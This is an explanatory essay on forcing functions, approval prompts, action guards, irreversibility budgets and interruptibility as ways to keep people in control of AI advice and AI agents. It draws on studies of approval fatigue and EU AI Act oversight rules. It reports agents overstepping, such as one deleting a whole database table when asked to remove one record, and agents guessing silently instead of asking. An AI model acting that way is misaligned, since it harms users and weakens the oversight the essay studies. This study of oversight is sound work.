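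Researchers can test whether a forcing step does more than interrupt people by comparing it with another step that requires similar effort, as well as with no step. Ghosh and colleagues did this, and the difference between their prompts suggests that what people think about matters, not just whether they stop to think.

Extra information might also explain this result. GPT-4o wrote the answer options for the assumptions prompt, including the assumptions behind each step, while the what-if questions came from a fixed template. The assumptions group therefore received extra information about the plan as well as a reason to think about it. Researchers could separate these two effects by showing another group the same assumptions without asking a question.

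If the forcing steps in the psychiatric experiment made people think but still failed, then inattention was not the main reason people followed bad advice. But if people clicked through the steps without thinking, the experiment shows only that the steps were too weak.

### Forcing only where the advice is likely to be wrong

Later researchers have also proposed using forcing selectively. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend adding the step only when the AI is not highly confident.

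*Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a system that responds to the user's trust instead. When someone's trust in the AI rose above 8 out of 10, the program showed its recommendation but made them wait ten seconds before deciding. This reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. When trust fell below 5, the program showed an "AI is thinking" message for ten seconds before the recommendation, which improved neither reliance nor accuracy. The method doesn't require detecting whether the advice is wrong, but a working product would need some way to measure trust as people use it.

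In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca and colleagues built a program that chooses what kind of help to give on each question. People had to decide which of two sets of exercises would suit a fictional person better. The program could show nothing, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or help on request. It chose according to the topic, whether the AI was right, and the user's need for cognition, initial knowledge and record on that topic. Together, these factors gave 64 possible situations. The researchers used data from 142 people to estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the expected accuracy in situation *s* with help of type *a*. To maximize accuracy, the program then chose the *a* with the highest *Q* in each situation.

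In a test with 316 people, those who used this program were significantly more accurate than those who always saw a recommendation with an explanation. People high in need for cognition got 75% of the questions right with the program and 59% on their own, while the AI alone got 71%. Their lead over the AI is under four points, with a standard error of about three, so it is much less certain than the gain over working alone. In a second experiment with 964 people, those who used the adaptive program were again more accurate. People high in need for cognition also trusted it more than the fixed design, so it doesn't seem to have annoyed people.

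However, the program was always given information about whether the AI was right, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. Because each question had only two options, this information also revealed the correct answer. When the goal was accuracy, the program mostly learned to hide the AI's advice when it was wrong and to show it with an explanation when it was right, so the gains came from withholding bad advice rather than from making people think about it.

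A real system would have to guess which advice is wrong. The meal experiment gives a rough idea of how good the guesses must be. Suppose a detector flags a share *r* of the wrong suggestions and, by mistake, a share *f* of the right ones. With *p*, *g* and *l* defined as in the break-even calculation,

net gain = *p* × *r* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *l*.

For forcing, *g* is 0.19 and *l* is 0.05. If the system hides the advice instead, people perform at their unaided accuracy, so *g* is about 0.41 and *l* is about 0.32. If a quarter of the advice is wrong, overall accuracy changes as follows.

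| What the detector flags | Forcing on flagged advice | Hiding flagged advice |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong advice, no right advice | +4.8 points | +10.3 points |
| 80% of wrong, 20% of right | +3.1 points | +3.4 points |
| 60% of wrong, 40% of right | +1.4 points | −3.5 points |
| Everything | +1.0 point | −13.8 points |

Hiding flagged advice is much better if the detector is nearly perfect, but forcing is safer with a poor detector, because the user still sees advice flagged by mistake. These numbers share the large uncertainty of the meal experiment. They also depend on the assumption that people respond to an occasional forcing step as they do to a constant one. In practice, a step that appears only for doubtful advice would act as a warning, and people might check less carefully when it did not appear.

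The AI's own confidence is the easiest signal for a detector to use, but a language model can invent a fact and present it confidently. The system would then add no step where the user most needs one. Predicting whether the user can correct the mistake would also help, because someone who doesn't know enough to find a better answer will gain little from being made to look for one.

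## Do forcing functions keep AI agents from doing harm?

A person can catch an AI's bad advice before acting on it, but an AI agent may delete files or make a payment before anyone has looked. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, point out that many such actions are hard to undo and that one wrong assumption can affect every later step. When an agent doesn't know something, it also tends to guess without saying so, which gives nobody a chance to object. In one of the paper's examples, from Microsoft's AI security testers, a user asks an agent to "get rid of" a single record and it deletes the whole database table.

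A forcing function for an agent therefore has to stop an action, whereas the designs in the 2021 meal experiment only had to improve a judgment. But if the agent needs a person's approval to act, that person's judgment still matters.

### Norman's kinds applied to agents

An approval prompt is an interlock because an AI agent's proposed action can't run until a person allows it. As with AI advice, software can't make the person think about the action before approving it.

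A ban on a whole class of actions is a lockout. For example, a company might forbid its agent from ever sending passwords outside the company. Wan and Bolton's rule calls for an interlock on deleting files instead, because an agent may have to delete some to tidy up a project. A lockout doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but the designer has to know in advance what to forbid.

Some interlocks have software check a specific condition instead of asking for general approval. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose a pause that blocks an agent's next action if a required detail is missing, if the agent cannot confirm the current state of the system, or if nobody has authorized a high-impact step. An agent told to "give Sarah a bonus" would have to find out which Sarah, how much and why before changing the payroll. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven families of AI models, the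 pause blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions. Its usability score on authorized tasks was 75–92%, so it also hindered some legitimate work.

A lock-in on the agent's own operation would be dangerous, because it would keep the agent running when someone wanted to stop it. AI safety researchers want people to be able to pause, redirect or stop an agent at any time, and to reverse its actions where possible. They call this interruptibility. Interruptibility also requires that the agent cannot tamper with the controls.

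An immediate stop can do damage too, for example if the agent is halfway through moving a database. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight, allows for this by requiring high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that lets them "come to a halt in a safe state". An agent might need a few seconds to finish or undo its current step, which amounts to a very short lock-in.

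### Which actions should wait for a person?

An agent that asks about every action soon buries its user in prompts. Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and handles files, tries to ask only about actions that are irreversible or potentially harmful. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe its "action guard", which works in four steps:

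1. Before an action runs, the guard looks up how the developer has labeled that type of action: always, maybe or never irreversible.
2. If the label is "never", as for scrolling a page, the action runs at once.
3. If the label is "always", as for uploading a file, the user has to approve or reject the action.
4. If the label is "maybe", as for clicking a button, a language model judges whether this particular action needs approval. If it does, the user gets a prompt. Otherwise the action runs.

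The "maybe" label is necessary because one button may open a menu while another buys a plane ticket. Magentic-UI also has an earlier interlock, which stops the agent from starting work until the user accepts its plan. Users can pause the agent at any point after that.

Asking only about irreversible actions could remove most prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's AI models, examined almost a million actions by agents and classed only 0.8% as irreversible. A guard that prompted only for those would interrupt the user about once in 125 actions. The figure is rough, because one of Anthropic's own models classified the actions. A guard like Magentic-UI's also depends on accurate labels. If the developer wrongly labels an action "never irreversible", the user gets no prompt.

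The guard considers each action separately, so it can miss a series of small actions that add up to something nobody would have approved. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes an "irreversibility budget" to deal with this in military agents. Each action *a* has a score *s*(*a*) between 0 and 1 for how irreversible it is. After *t* actions, the running total is

*I*(*t*) = *s*(*a*₁) + *s*(*a*₂) + … + *s*(*a*ₜ).

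When the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must pause until a person authorizes it to continue. With a limit of 5, it would pause after 50 actions that scored 0.1 each, or after five that scored 1. The agent must also present its planned actions and their expected total in advance. Agents in a group also have a shared limit. In Sahoo's example, eight surveillance drones have a limit of 5 each but a shared limit of 25, so the group would have to pause before every drone had reached its own limit.

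The budget replaces many small approvals with a few larger ones, which should make each one easier to take seriously. But the agent pauses only once the total has reached the limit, so a final action with a score of 1 could take the total from just under 5 to almost 6. Checking the score before each action would fix this. Actions that are harmless separately but harmful together are a harder problem, because adding up their scores will not reveal the danger.

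It is also unclear what happens to the total after a person authorizes the agent to continue. Sahoo illustrates the scheme with an invented mission in which the drones never reach their limit. The share of the budget remaining falls to 71%, yet a later overall score implies that it has risen to at least 86%. A running total can't fall, so someone must have reset it or raised the limit, but Sahoo mentions neither. If every authorization resets the total, the budget becomes another approval prompt that appears less often.

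### How carefully do people read approval prompts?

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that four relied on frequent approval prompts at least some of the time. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action covered by a permission policy and did not let users approve actions in advance. Michael and Roesner note that people often grant too many permissions when prompts overwhelm them. This is part of approval fatigue, the decline in attention when people have to approve many actions.

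Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. Users of Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, approved 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent presented for approval. They may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so this figure doesn't measure how often they caught a danger. But it suggests that people read plans more closely than individual commands, perhaps because a plan describes the whole job and users see plans less often.

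A quarter of interactive sessions also began with prompts turned off, and 62% of users had at some point either turned them off or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command. Unlike the drivers who disconnected the seat-belt interlock, these users did not have to tamper with anything, because the product let them do this.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to find out whether people catch dangerous commands. The testers did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

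Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and worked equally well at any point in a session.

The decline looks like approval fatigue, but differences among testers could also explain it. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. Fatigue can't be the whole problem, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

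The test also differs from ordinary work. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose from a bad command and might have been more careful with their own projects. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The score does not account for false alarms. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands its check would have blocked in this test.

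Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database. Of those with the automated check, 2.4% did. The difference is in the same direction as in the test, but it is weaker evidence because users chose their own settings and the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

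Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because approval prompts slow its product down. It published the results while announcing that the automated check would replace those prompts as the default on its individual and team plans from August 14, 2026. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these limits to explain easily.

### Would a second reviewer help?

A cautious designer might let a command run only if it passes the automated check and the user approves it when prompted. Anthropic's figures show how much this would have helped in the test.

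| | Check stopped the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person stopped the command** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together they would have stopped 943 commands (137 + 800 + 6). That raises the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, and users would still have to answer every prompt.

People added so little partly because they tended to miss the same commands as the check. They stopped 15% of the commands that the check stopped, but only 5% of those it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed instead of 6. Perhaps some commands were hard for anyone to recognize as dangerous.

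If a person makes the final decision, they can undo most of the benefit of a good check by approving the commands it flags. If people were as inattentive as the testers, this arrangement would stop only the 137 commands that both the check and the testers caught, or 13.0%. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because people should pay more attention to a rare prompt with a warning than to another routine request.

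Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems for remote biometric identification, which recognize people at a distance by features such as their faces. According to the European Commission's text, an organization using such a system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This requirement is an interlock on the organization's next step, such as questioning the person the system identified.

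The two-person requirement has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. It is not yet in force for other uses either. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives its application date as December 2, 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that a recent amendment, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the date from August 2, 2026.

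Two reviewers help only if each checks properly. If each independently catches a share *c* of the errors, together they catch 1 − (1 − *c*)². Two people who each catch 80% would catch 96% together, while two who each catch 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, would catch only about 25%. The word "separately" in the law matters because a second reviewer who knows that the first has approved a match may simply agree, in which case the formula would overstate the benefit.

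### Interrupting the agent instead of approving each step

Some users let the agent work until they see a problem, then step in. Anthropic's February 2026 study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. The study also measured interruptions per turn, which is one stretch of work by the agent. New users interrupted in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%.

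Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent rather than a loss of interest. People who approve each step rarely need to interrupt, but once they turn the prompts off, they have to watch for trouble. This is plausible, but the figures do not show that the interruptions prevented harm. People most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or correct it (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the corrections may have stopped a dangerous action, but the study does not count these separately.

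*SWE-chat* (2026), a separate study of real coding sessions, found a lower rate of interruption in Claude Code, between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns depending on how people used it. Users objected to the agent's work much more often, after about 46% of prompts, so they were clearly paying attention to the results. But an objection can come too late if the agent has already deleted the data or sent the message.

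*SWE-chat* also found that the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only 3.0–3.2% of turns, less often than users interrupted it, but Anthropic had found that Claude Code asked more often than users interrupted it. It would therefore be risky to rely on the agent to ask when it is unsure.

Interruption works best for mistakes that take time to develop and that someone can reverse. An irreversible action needs a forcing function that acts beforehand. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers or staff are using. Human review added only six catches in 1,053 in the test, but 110 dangerous commands got past both the person and the check, and one such command could do serious damage on a live system. An engineer examining one important change to a familiar system may also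 do better than a tester facing another routine prompt, though the test did not measure this.

Organizations can measure how carefully their reviewers check an agent's proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) warns that if approvals are a formality, an agent has more autonomy in practice than it does under the organization's policy. It recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends a test much like Anthropic's, in which reviewers receive proposals with planted errors while the system blocks the actions from running. Before relying on its reviewers' approval, a bank could use this test to find out whether they catch bad proposals.
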